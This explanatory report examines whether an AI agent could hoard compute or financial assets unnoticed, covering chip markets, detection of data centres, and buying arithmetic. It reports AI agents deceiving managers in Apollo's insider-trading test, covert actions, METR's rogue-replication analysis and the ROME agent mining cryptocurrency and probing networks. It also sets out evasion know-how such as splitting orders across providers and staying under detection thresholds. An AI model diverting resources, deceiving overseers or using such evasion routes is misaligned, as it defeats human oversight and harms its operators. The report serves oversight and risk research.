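Anyone who buys AI chips depends on a handful of manufacturers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Most finished chips go to a few very large customers. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

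Many users of these chips don't own them. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute through long-term contracts with cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The two sides negotiate such contracts privately. Smaller customers can rent chips by the hour from cloud companies or online marketplaces, and hourly rental is the only part of the market with many public prices.

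### What rental prices reveal

Those prices vary with the region, the number of chips in a server and whether the customer pays in advance. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) listed hourly rates from $1.49 to $6.98 for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that first shipped in 2022.

Several companies combine such prices into an index. Ornn's index tracks the prices at which people actually rented chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines a weighted average of cloud and marketplace prices with surveys of contract prices. The index is designed to resist jumps when the mix of listings changes, but this would also make it respond less when a buyer clears out one small marketplace.

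Futures prices would be another public signal, but the main exchanges don't have them yet. CME Group (2026), a large US exchange operator, planned to launch futures on rents for Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips on October 5, 2026. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has since extended its review twice, so trading is unlikely to start before 2027, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. CME's contracts would pay out in cash, so an agent couldn't use them to obtain chips.

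The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented rental market in which buyers and sellers settle most prices in opaque private deals. Some price indices rely partly on rates that providers post and can change at will. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the startup Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indices of hourly and short-term rents would be cheap to manipulate because they draw on so few trades. An honest customer with a large order could also move one by accident for the same reason.

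Rents also swing widely without any hidden buyer. The investor Tunguz (2026) noted that the B200's price on Ornn's index rose 114% in six weeks, from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents and attributes it to fast-growing demand for AI models and to AI companies spending newly raised money.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership records cover much more of the market than prices do. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which combines company disclosures with outside analysts' estimates. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a specific company and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

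These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a chip twice as powerful as an H100 as two, rather than counts of physical chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, which closely matches them.

Some chips may be untraced only because their owner, such as a university or a medium-sized company, has never published how many it has. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million untraced H100-equivalents, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very high, since a million would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

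Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal who uses it or where it is. Epoch AI tracks ownership, so if an agent rented 10,000 chips from Amazon, they would still count among the 15.7 million as Amazon's. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers facilities that house only about 15% of the total.

### Finding the building

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Operators usually cool a site this size with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a building this small therefore looks odd from above.

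Smaller facilities look more ordinary. A facility with a thousand H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container cooled by common air-conditioning units.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, the two researchers think hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

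Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which investigators could plausibly check one by one. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000.

Observing a data centre from outside does little to identify who is renting its chips. Its location may be public, but its cooling towers look the same whoever the customer is.

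### Renting 10,000 chips for a year

If the agent rented 10,000 H100s, it would be renting 0.05% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold, or 0.06% of the roughly 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025.

It is also tiny compared with new supply. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate, a stock of 20.2 million at the end of 2025 implies that about 5.2 million arrived in the last quarter:

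$$20.2\times\left(1-3.3^{-1/4}\right)\approx 5.2$$

With slower growth of 2.5-fold a year, the figure would be about 4.1 million. Either way, chipmakers were selling the equivalent of 10,000 H100s every four or five hours.

Ten thousand chips running all year use 87.6 million chip-hours. The cost depends heavily on the hourly price the agent pays. The second and fourth prices below come from *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), and the other two come from IntuitionLabs.

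| Hourly price | What it is | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | Cheapest marketplace listing | $131 million |
| $3.39 | Median from one price-comparison service | $297 million |
| $5.97 | Amazon's prepaid blocks | $523 million |
| $12.29 | Dearest large cloud provider | $1.08 billion |

At the median price, an agent with $2 billion could rent about 67,000 H100s for a year, roughly 0.4% of the running stock. It might get a discount for such a large order, or it might find that no provider had that many available.

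Whether renting 10,000 chips would move the price depends on how much of the world's stock is available to rent. The square-root law cannot be applied here because nobody publishes a reliable daily volume. A rougher method is to estimate how far rents must rise before other customers give up 10,000 chips. Suppose supply is fixed for now and a 1% rise in rents makes customers use 0.2% less. If all 16 million chips are effectively in one market, rents rise by about 0.3%, which nobody would notice.

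But most chips are committed to long contracts or to their owners' own work. If only 1% were available by the hour, and that supply were fixed, the agent would be taking one chip in sixteen, and rents would rise by about a third. Both the 0.2% and the 1% are guesses. Real markets are probably somewhere in between, since providers can offer more chips by the hour when hourly rents jump. Even a rise of a third would be smaller than the 40% that SemiAnalysis attributed to ordinary demand. So the purchase might well move a rental index, but the movement wouldn't reveal an unusual customer.

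### What the provider can see

The company that rents out the chips is much better placed to notice. It has the customer's account and payment details, and it can measure how much power the servers draw and how much data they send and receive. A customer who spends $297 million a year with one provider would have a sales manager, a negotiated contract and probably a credit check.

The same order would be less visible if it were split among many providers. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. If 10,000 chips were spread evenly among them, each would rent out about 133, for $4 million a year at the median price. Like the banks that sold swaps to Archegos, each provider would know its own customer well but have little idea of the total. The customer would still need 75 accounts in somebody's name and a way to pay for all of them, and the chips would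 be less useful for any job that needs them close together.

It is unclear how carefully compute providers check their customers. The CFTC asked for comments on whether compute markets raise greater concerns about money laundering and customer identity than older commodity markets do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include reporting of compute use, but only two include identity checks by compute providers.

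### How much a rogue agent could get

The best-known analysis of this question is by METR (2024), a research group that tests how well AI systems can act on their own. METR considered rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, acquire hardware and run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to such agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers.

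METR at first expected money to be an obstacle for rogue agents, but changed its mind after looking at how much even fairly weak agents might earn, for instance from business email scams that trick companies into sending payments. With 5% of that market, rogue agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR had also expected agents without legal standing to struggle to get chips, but concluded that there were many ways around this.

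If the agents earn $300 million a year and spend it all on renting H100s, they can rent about 10,000 at the median price, the same number as in the example above. The number of workers these chips can run depends on the size of the model. If its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) fill 5 terabytes, a single copy needs about 64 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 10,000 chips would hold about 156 copies. Each copy can handle many tasks at once, so thousands of workers seem possible, but millions would require a much smaller model or far more hardware.

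The 5% is only an illustration, and it assumes that the agents could compete with established criminals and keep the proceeds. Spending the money may also be harder than stealing it, because a provider can close an account overnight and governments could make identity checks stricter once they knew that rogue agents were renting chips. But servers with eight H100s are a standard product that many small companies rent out, so blocking every sale would be hard.

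METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of such agents, according to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, Pulse Augur's machine-written summary of the analysis. But having "millions of workers" is not the same as controlling the world's compute. Renting even 5% of the 16 million running chips would cost about $24 billion a year at the median price, roughly eighty times the scam income.

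An agent that already works inside an AI company might not need to buy computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 10,000 would be 0.25% of their combined total or slightly more. If the agent diverted that many from the company, there would be no purchase, payment or new account to find, and only the company's own records of what its machines were running could reveal the diversion.

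In 2026, METR studied this possibility with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start "minimal rogue deployments", for example to acquire more compute. This does not mean that the models would want to. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

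## Tests and incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent would hoard resources in secret only if it had both the ability and the tendency to do so. Most tests measure either ability, meaning what an agent can do when asked, or tendency, meaning what it does without being asked.

### Software that learns to execute orders

Researchers have trained software to execute large orders since at least 2006, mostly by reinforcement learning. The program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the highest reward, which in this case means those that keep trading costs low. Researchers usually compare the results with TWAP (time-weighted average price), a strategy that splits an order into equal parts and trades them at regular intervals.

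Historical records are poor training data for a trading program because they can't show how the market would have reacted to the program's own orders. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) therefore used a simulated order book in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*. Simulated offers arrive, disappear and trade at random, at rates that match those for France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012. The program had ten minutes to buy 25 units of stock, each about the size of a typical order. Every 25 seconds it could buy nothing, half the shares on offer at the best price, or all of them.

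After about 500,000 practice runs, the program's average cost was 0.259, compared with 0.365 for TWAP. That is 29% lower, but at a share price of about 100 the saving is only 0.4 basis points. The program bought quickly when many shares were on offer and waited when few were. The simulated order book responds the same way whoever moved the price, and no trader in it looks for a persistent buyer, so the program was not learning to hide.

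*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) used a more crowded simulated market, including traders who react to order-book imbalances and another large trader building or selling a position. The program it tested also beat the standard schedules, but was still trained to maximize revenue.

Other tests replay real prices. *RL-Exec* (2025) tested a program that sold bitcoin at February 2020 prices. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models with no special training in execution. The model first planned how to split an order over the available time, then adjusted the quantity every minute by up to half. The orders were for 100 to 10,000 shares over 10 to 60 minutes, at prices from the Shenzhen exchange in April 2026.

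| Test | Saving against TWAP | Same saving on $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Espana and colleagues, simulated shares | 0.4 basis points | $80,000 |
| *RL-Exec*, bitcoin over 30 minutes | 2.25 basis points | $450,000 |
| *RL-Exec*, bitcoin over an hour | 7.59 basis points | $1.5 million |
| Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 1.02 basis points | $200,000 |
| Shen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.52 basis points | $100,000 |

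The last column extrapolates far beyond the orders tested. The Shenzhen orders were worth about $21,000 on average, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek's gain is 0.15 to 2.12 basis points. Even so, the largest saving is less than 0.1% of the money spent.

In the Shenzhen test, the model's orders never changed the replayed prices, so its savings came from predicting prices over the next few minutes, not from reducing its own price impact. Almgren and Chriss found that gains from predicting prices don't grow with the size of the order. The model's savings also shrank when it had more time to trade, because prices became harder to predict.

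A cheaper schedule isn't necessarily harder to detect. In one of the published examples, the model sold 100, 200 or 300 shares every minute. Bouchaud and colleagues said that regular patterns of this kind would help an observer find a metaorder.

### Do the savings survive in live markets?

There is little public evidence of how AI agents trade in live markets. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, says most results still come from historical data or dry runs, with little testing under live conditions. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) describes a persistent gap between simulated and live performance, and notes that many earlier studies ignored the effect of the agent's own trades on the price. Shen and colleagues leave live trading to future work.

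Savings could disappear in several ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that a program trained on one exchange may have learned that exchange's fees and queueing rules, which may not apply elsewhere. The same review notes that a program with good average results can still occasionally fail to complete an order. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) trained separate programs for different levels of liquidity and volatility. Some did 8–10% better in the conditions they were trained for, but it was difficult to tell which conditions the market was in.

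Firms use such systems. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and hedge funds train execution programs in simulated markets before trading real money with them. Firms have little reason to publish what works, so the best private systems may well be better than the published ones.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Several AI traders might also restrain their trading together without being told to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using a simulated market based on Kyle's model. Two traders know what an asset is worth, and each purchase by either one raises the price both pay.

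Let g be the gap between the asset's value and its average value, and λ the price rise per share. If the traders compete, each buys g/(3λ) and earns g²/(9λ). If they acted as one, each would buy only g/(4λ) and earn more:

$$\frac{g^2/(8\lambda)}{g^2/(9\lambda)}=1.125$$

So perfect cooperation is worth an extra 12.5%. But each trader could earn more in the short run by buying more while the other holds back.

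Dou and colleagues replaced the two traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation, and updates the score after the action produces a result. It usually picks the highest-scoring action but sometimes picks one at random, less often as it learns. The programs could not communicate, and each observed only the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price.

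When others did little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would, roughly three-quarters of the possible gain. By the arithmetic above, each program therefore traded about an eighth less than a competitor would.

The programs achieved this by reacting to the last price. Both kept holding back if it had moved only moderately with the asset's value, but if it had moved too far, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which lowered their profits, and then held back again. To test this, the researchers added an artificial order to the random trading. The programs ignored an order worth 0.25% of their usual one but traded aggressively when it was 2.5% or more. When the programs couldn't see the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

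When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as random traders happen to be buying too. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and it gives large orders a low score. It then stops placing them, so the score stays low even though the loss was bad luck. If a large order does well by luck, its score is too high at first, but the program keeps placing large orders until the average comes out right. In this setting, when the researchers forced one program to trade more, the other did not retaliate.

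In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement, and there was none. Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers would not count the learning flaw as collusion. For someone monitoring AI traders, the absence of messages to intercept matters more than the name.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

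The experiment is good evidence about these programs in this market. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and ran each one until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. They got similar results with many other settings, though the extra profits shrank as they increased the number of programs towards nine.

It is weaker evidence about real markets, and Dou and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period were one second of a 6.5-hour trading day, that would be between three and 8,500 years, so real traders' programs would have to do most of their learning in simulation. Goldstein (2026) says data limitations make the question hard to study in real markets. He argues that experiments on algorithms generalise better than experiments on people, which may be true of the algorithms, but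 the market they trade in is still invented.

The programs also never accumulated anything, because each asset expired at the end of its period. Holding back by an eighth would barely help a buyer hide, and a buyer with a quota would have to make up the difference later. In follow-up work that Goldstein describes, programs that plan ahead learned to push prices up together and then sell, causing bubbles and crashes, the opposite of buying unnoticed.

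### The insider-trading test

In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated job as a trader. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which rebuilds the test, the model manages a portfolio for an invented firm and receives an insider tip, knowing that management would not approve of trading on it. GPT-4 traded on the tip, then hid the real reason when reporting to its manager.

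Nobody had told the model to trade on the tip or to leave it out of its report, so the result concerns what the model tends to do. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve intent to deceive. The model's stated goal was to make money, and management's disapproval had no bearing on that goal. This explains the trade better than the report, since leaving out the tip earned the portfolio nothing.

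The post presenting *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a test of whether models would misuse customers' money, mentions failed attempts to replicate the trade in Apollo's experiment. According to the post, most models probably treat breaking the law as one more drawback to weigh against the gains, though OpenAI's o1-preview seemed more reluctant.

The concealment doesn't require an advanced model. *When Agents Collude* (2026) shows one run of a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it would leave the tip out of its report, then told the manager that it had relied only on public data. A single run can't show how often this happens.

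Newer models have faced broader tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations* measured how often models took covert actions in 24 simulated environments:

| Model | Covert actions |
|---|---|
| o3 | 5.12% |
| GPT-5 | 2.46% |
| GPT-5, helpful-only version | 28.36% |

A helpful-only version is trained to follow requests but doesn't get the usual safety training. GPT-5 could evidently act covertly, but safety training made it do so far less often, which explains the gap between the two versions. A developer that skipped this training, or somebody who undid it, would have a much less honest agent.

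According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's summary of its later tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed no evidence in July 2026 of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Two months earlier, Meta's Muse Spark had shown the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so low rates of deception are hard to interpret.

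Asking the model afterwards isn't a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. An agent that had bought too much wheat might likewise report honestly that it thought the purchase was allowed.

### Unauthorised mining during ROME's training

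The closest known case of an AI agent taking resources outside a designed test involves a model called ROME. A team using Alibaba's cloud trained ROME to write software and carry out tasks on computers, and described the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025).

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured server, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

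The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been asked to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

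On one reading, this is what Omohundro predicted. An agent with some other goal acquired money-making capacity it had no permission to use. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during reinforcement learning.

Alternatively, the mining may have been an artefact of training. Reinforcement learning makes an agent try many actions, and the large body of code used to train a model probably includes mining software. The agent could start such a program without any plan for the proceeds. The team doesn't report how much the agent mined, who would have received the money or whether the agent ever tried to spend it. It also doesn't report any reasoning in which the agent explained why it wanted the currency. Without such evidence, the incident shows that an agent can divert resources without instructions, but not that the agent was seeking them for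 later use.

The two readings make little difference for detection. Either way, the team lost computing power and noticed because of a firewall. Its training curves had shown no sign of the problem, and market prices could not have revealed it because the agent bought nothing.

The team responded by building training examples in which an agent faces a security temptation during an ordinary task and chooses the safe option. In its paper, the team calls for more systematic study of the problem.

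### Earning money and opening accounts

An agent without capital would have to earn some first. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sketches a cycle in which an agent sells its work, receives cryptocurrency, pays for its own computing and eventually runs copies of itself. The cycle relies on cryptocurrency because whoever has the keys controls the money, while an agent with no legal identity would struggle to use an ordinary bank. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that the cycle is technically feasible but doesn't report a trial of it.

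The first step has become much more plausible. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects, such as animation and architectural design, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index doesn't test whether an agent could find clients, get paid and keep the money, because it measures only the quality of the work.

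On the published evidence, getting an account remains the harder step, because identity checks still stopped the systems in Grey and Segerie's review. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't remove the need to pass these checks for somebody who wants to buy shares. The checks may matter less for buying computing power, if a provider accepts cryptocurrency and does little to verify customers.

METR judged that small rogue deployments were possible at four AI companies. Such deployments would need neither money nor an account, but this finding is also about what AI agents are able to do. ROME is evidence that something similar can happen without anyone asking for it, though on a small scale and in a form that a firewall could detect.

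### The test that nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could accumulate a large position without anyone noticing. The execution studies rewarded low trading costs, and the largest order in the Shenzhen test was for 10,000 shares. Dou and colleagues' programs held nothing from one period to the next. Apollo's trader hid from its manager the reason for a purchase, but not the purchase itself from the market. The other execution systems in *Agentic Quantitative Trading* interpret trading instructions, rebalance portfolios or check trades for safety. A private firm or a government may have run such a test without publishing it.

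A useful test of an agent's ability to hide large purchases would put it in a simulated market where other traders profit from spotting large buyers and a regulator can see account records. Researchers would measure how much the agent held when the traders first noticed it and when the regulator did. To test whether the agent tends to overbuy and hide it without being told to, they would give it an ordinary purchasing job with a clear limit, say nothing about secrecy, and see whether it bought more than the job required and, if so, whether it reported the excess.

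## How much could be acquired before it showed

Nobody has run such a test, so the best available guide is arithmetic. The estimates below are original, untested calculations from the inputs stated with them. They assume that the agent has $2 billion, a legal way to trade and no deadline, and that it wants the assets themselves.

### One company over a year

The invented company has 200 million shares at $50 each, and a million of them trade each day. Over a year of 250 trading days, turnover equals 125% of the company's shares. A buyer's stake after a year is this turnover multiplied by its fraction of trading, so a buyer with 1% of trading gets 1.25% of the company.

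Large orders commonly make up between 1% and 10% of trading while they run. In *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, the median hidden order on Hyperliquid made up about 3.4% of trading while it ran, and a quarter of hidden orders made up about 20% or more. Those orders were mostly small and short, so they don't show whether a buyer could keep up such a pace for a year without being noticed.

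The table gives two price effects. The first comes from the square-root law, assuming a daily volatility of 2% and a Y of 1. That Y is on the high side, since Vasaikar got values between 0.5 and 1 for Apple across nine ways of reconstructing orders. The second is the lasting effect, assuming that buying 1% of a company raises its price by 1% to 2%.

| Share of trading | Stake after a year | Cost | Square-root law, at the peak | Lasting effect | Trading days to reach 5% |
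|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | $125 million | 3.2% | 1.3–2.5% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 6.25% | $625 million | 7.1% | 6–13% | 200 |
| 10% | 12.5% | $1.25 billion | 10% | 13–25% | 100 |

The costs do not include the price rise. In a company with annual share turnover of 300%, the stakes would be 2.4 times as large, and the buyer taking 10% of trading volume would reach a 5% stake in about 42 trading days.

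The multiplier of one to two is uncertain. In *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, Chaudhry (2026) puts the usual estimate for a single stock at about two, while commenting on another paper's argument that the usual methods can be wrong by orders of magnitude. In *Granular Instrumental Variables*, Hahn, He and colleagues (2026) cite estimates from 0.3 to 1.2.

Some proposed corrections lower the estimated multiplier and others raise it. Wang (2025), in *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses*, attributes about 29% of the initial price response to real improvements in the companies, which lowers the multiplier from about 0.8 to 0.6. He, Kondor and Li (2025), in *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing*, calculate that standard methods capture only about 40% of the true slope of investors' demand. Applied in full, that correction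 would raise a multiplier from two to five.

### Price or disclosure first?

The company's share price ordinarily moves about 32% in a year, so even the largest rise in the table is less than one standard deviation. Suppose an observer becomes suspicious when the lasting effect reaches two standard deviations. The effect grows with the number of trading days T, while the noise grows with √T. With a multiplier M and a share of trading φ, the two meet when

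$$\frac{M\varphi T}{200}=2\times 0.02\sqrt{T}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{stake}=\frac{\varphi T}{200}=\frac{0.32}{M^2\varphi}$$

With 10% of trading and a multiplier of one, the agent could acquire a stake of 320% before its buying showed in the price, which means it could buy the whole company first. The stake falls to 80% with a multiplier of two and 13% with a multiplier of five. All three figures are above the 5% disclosure threshold, so the agent would have to disclose its stake before its buying showed in the price.

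Subtracting the overall market's movement might halve the noise, which would cut each of these stakes to a quarter. With a multiplier of five, the 10% buyer would then be detectable from the price at a stake of 3.2%, before it had to disclose. This result requires the highest estimate of the multiplier and an observer who already has a good idea of what the price should have been.

Other traders could notice the buying well before either. If trades average 200 shares, the company's stock trades about 5,000 times a day. Under the detection formula, with a threshold of three standard deviations, a 10% buyer stands out within two days and a 5% buyer in two days to five weeks. A 1% buyer takes at least nine months to detect, and decades if other people's trades are strongly correlated. The difference is so large because the observer is in effect looking for pairs of trades with the same origin.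 Bouchaud and colleagues point out that the chance of two trades both coming from the buyer is φ², which is one in 100 for the 10% buyer and one in 10,000 for the 1% buyer.

Those traders would know only that somebody was buying. A filing would probably reveal the buyer's name, though it might not be the one required at 5% ownership. The 10% buyer would take 20 trading days to reach the $100 million threshold for filing quarterly lists of holdings, and the 1% buyer would take 200. If they want influence, they must also notify the company and the antitrust authorities at $130 million, which they would reach after 26 and 260 trading days.

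### The whole US stock market

Rosenblatt puts the value of US shares traded each day in 2025 at $824 billion, and Cboe puts it at $1.1 trillion. Both count about 17.6 billion shares a day, so the gap must come from how they value the shares. The average traded share is worth about $47 by Rosenblatt's figures and $62 by Cboe's.

Other figures fit the lower count better. Bloomberg's *US Stock Turnover Tops $1 Trillion a Day Amid Trading Surge* (2026) called January 2026 a record month, at $1.03 trillion a day. It could not have been a record if the 2025 average had been $1.1 trillion. November 2025 was the highest month Rosenblatt had recorded up to then, at $975 billion a day. The SEC charges a fee on share sales, and the sales forecast in its *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) works out to about $1.0 trillion per trading day for April to August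 2026.

At $824 billion a day, 1% of trading comes to about $2.06 trillion a year. SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2025) values the whole market at $68.2 trillion, so that amount would buy about 3% of it. With Cboe's higher trading figure, the amount would be $2.75 trillion, or 4% of the market.

Some of this trading is in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of assets and trade like shares. ETFs made up 28.7% of share volume in February 2026, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026). The data firm ETF Action counted $287 billion of ETF trading in one session it described as average. Excluding that amount from each day's trading, 1% of the rest is about $1.3 trillion a year.

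The agent's portfolio would also be lopsided, because it would buy securities in proportion to how much they trade rather than to company size. In December 2025, Rosenblatt found that Nvidia, Tesla and one large index fund accounted for 12.76% of all the money traded, so about an eighth of the agent's money would go into those three.

The price effect depends enormously on the method. The VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, averaged 19% a year in 2025, which is about 1.2% a day. The agent's purchases equal 2.5 days of total volume, so the square-root law gives

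$$1.2\%\times\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.9\%$$

The other rows below multiply the 3% stake by estimates of how many dollars the market's value rises for each dollar invested. Hahn and colleagues re-estimated that increase twice, first from the quarterly holdings of twelve groups of investors and then from six of those groups.

| Method | Rise per dollar invested | Effect of buying 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard asset-pricing models | $0.05–0.10 | 0.15–0.3% |
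| Square-root law | not applicable | 1.9% |
| Hahn and colleagues, twelve groups | $4.46–5.05 | 13–15% |
| Hahn and colleagues, six groups | $8.70–9.42 | 26–28% |

The twelve-group estimates are close to the five dollars that Gabaix and Koijen found. But the twelve-group version failed a statistical test of its assumptions, while the six-group version passed, so five dollars may be too low.

### Why the two methods disagree

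The square-root law measures an order against trading volume, and US shares trade so often that $2 trillion is only two and a half days' volume. Much of that volume is traders passing the same shares back and forth. The multiplier measures the purchase against everything investors own, and shows how far prices must rise before investors permanently sell 3% of it.

Under the square-root law, the second half of the year's buying adds only 0.6 of the 1.9 percentage points. In Bouchaud's theory, later purchases have this smaller effect only during the few weeks in which investors stick to their old prices. After that, the effects of successive months add up, so the total grows in proportion to the amount bought.

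The multiplier is the better guide to a year of steady buying, while the square-root law is better for an order that takes hours or days. Bouchaud attributes the larger multiplier for the whole market than for one company to the way buying one stock slightly raises the prices of similar stocks. Added up across an index, these small effects come to roughly the factor of five that Gabaix and Koijen found.

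Even a 15% rise might not look suspicious. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 16.4% in 2025, and few people would attribute an ordinary good year to a hidden buyer.

Filings would expose this buyer much sooner. It would own 3% of the average company, but over 5% of any company whose market value is less than 50 days of its own trading volume. Its banks and brokers would also almost certainly notice its size. InvestmentNews' *Peak ETF mania?* (2025) reported that investors had put a record $1.4 trillion into US ETFs in 2025, and the agent would be investing more new money than all of them combined.

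### A small company, gold, wheat and computing power

If a company is worth $300 million, trades $600,000 a day and has a daily volatility of 4%, a buyer who accounted for 10% of trading would need a year to acquire 5% of it, for $15 million. The square-root law gives a peak price increase of 20%, and a multiplier of two gives a lasting increase of 10%. Both are smaller than the stock's ordinary movement of 63% a year.

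Small stocks have wider bid-ask spreads. The median is 21.4 basis points in the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies and 6.4 in the S&P 500, according to Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026). The difference hardly matters here, since paying half the spread on $15 million costs about $16,000. At 500 trades a day, counting buys and sells would reveal the buyer's presence within two and a half to twenty days.

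Gold is the easiest case. If $100 billion of it trades each day, an agent that accounts for 1% of trading can buy about 15.5 tonnes for $2 billion in two days. Assuming volatility of 1% a day, the square-root law implies that this raises the price by at most 0.14%. Bouchaud argues that his formula for lasting impact also applies to commodity futures, and here it gives about 0.002%. But most gold trading involves claims on gold rather than bars, so taking physical delivery could be slower and more conspicuous.

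At $250 a tonne, $2 billion buys about two-thirds as much wheat as the Soviet Union bought in 1972. Wheat prices had risen 42% by that September. If the rise is proportional to the amount bought, a $2 billion purchase would raise prices by 29%. This estimate is probably too high, because other countries were also buying in 1972. An export sale this large would appear in an official report the next business day.

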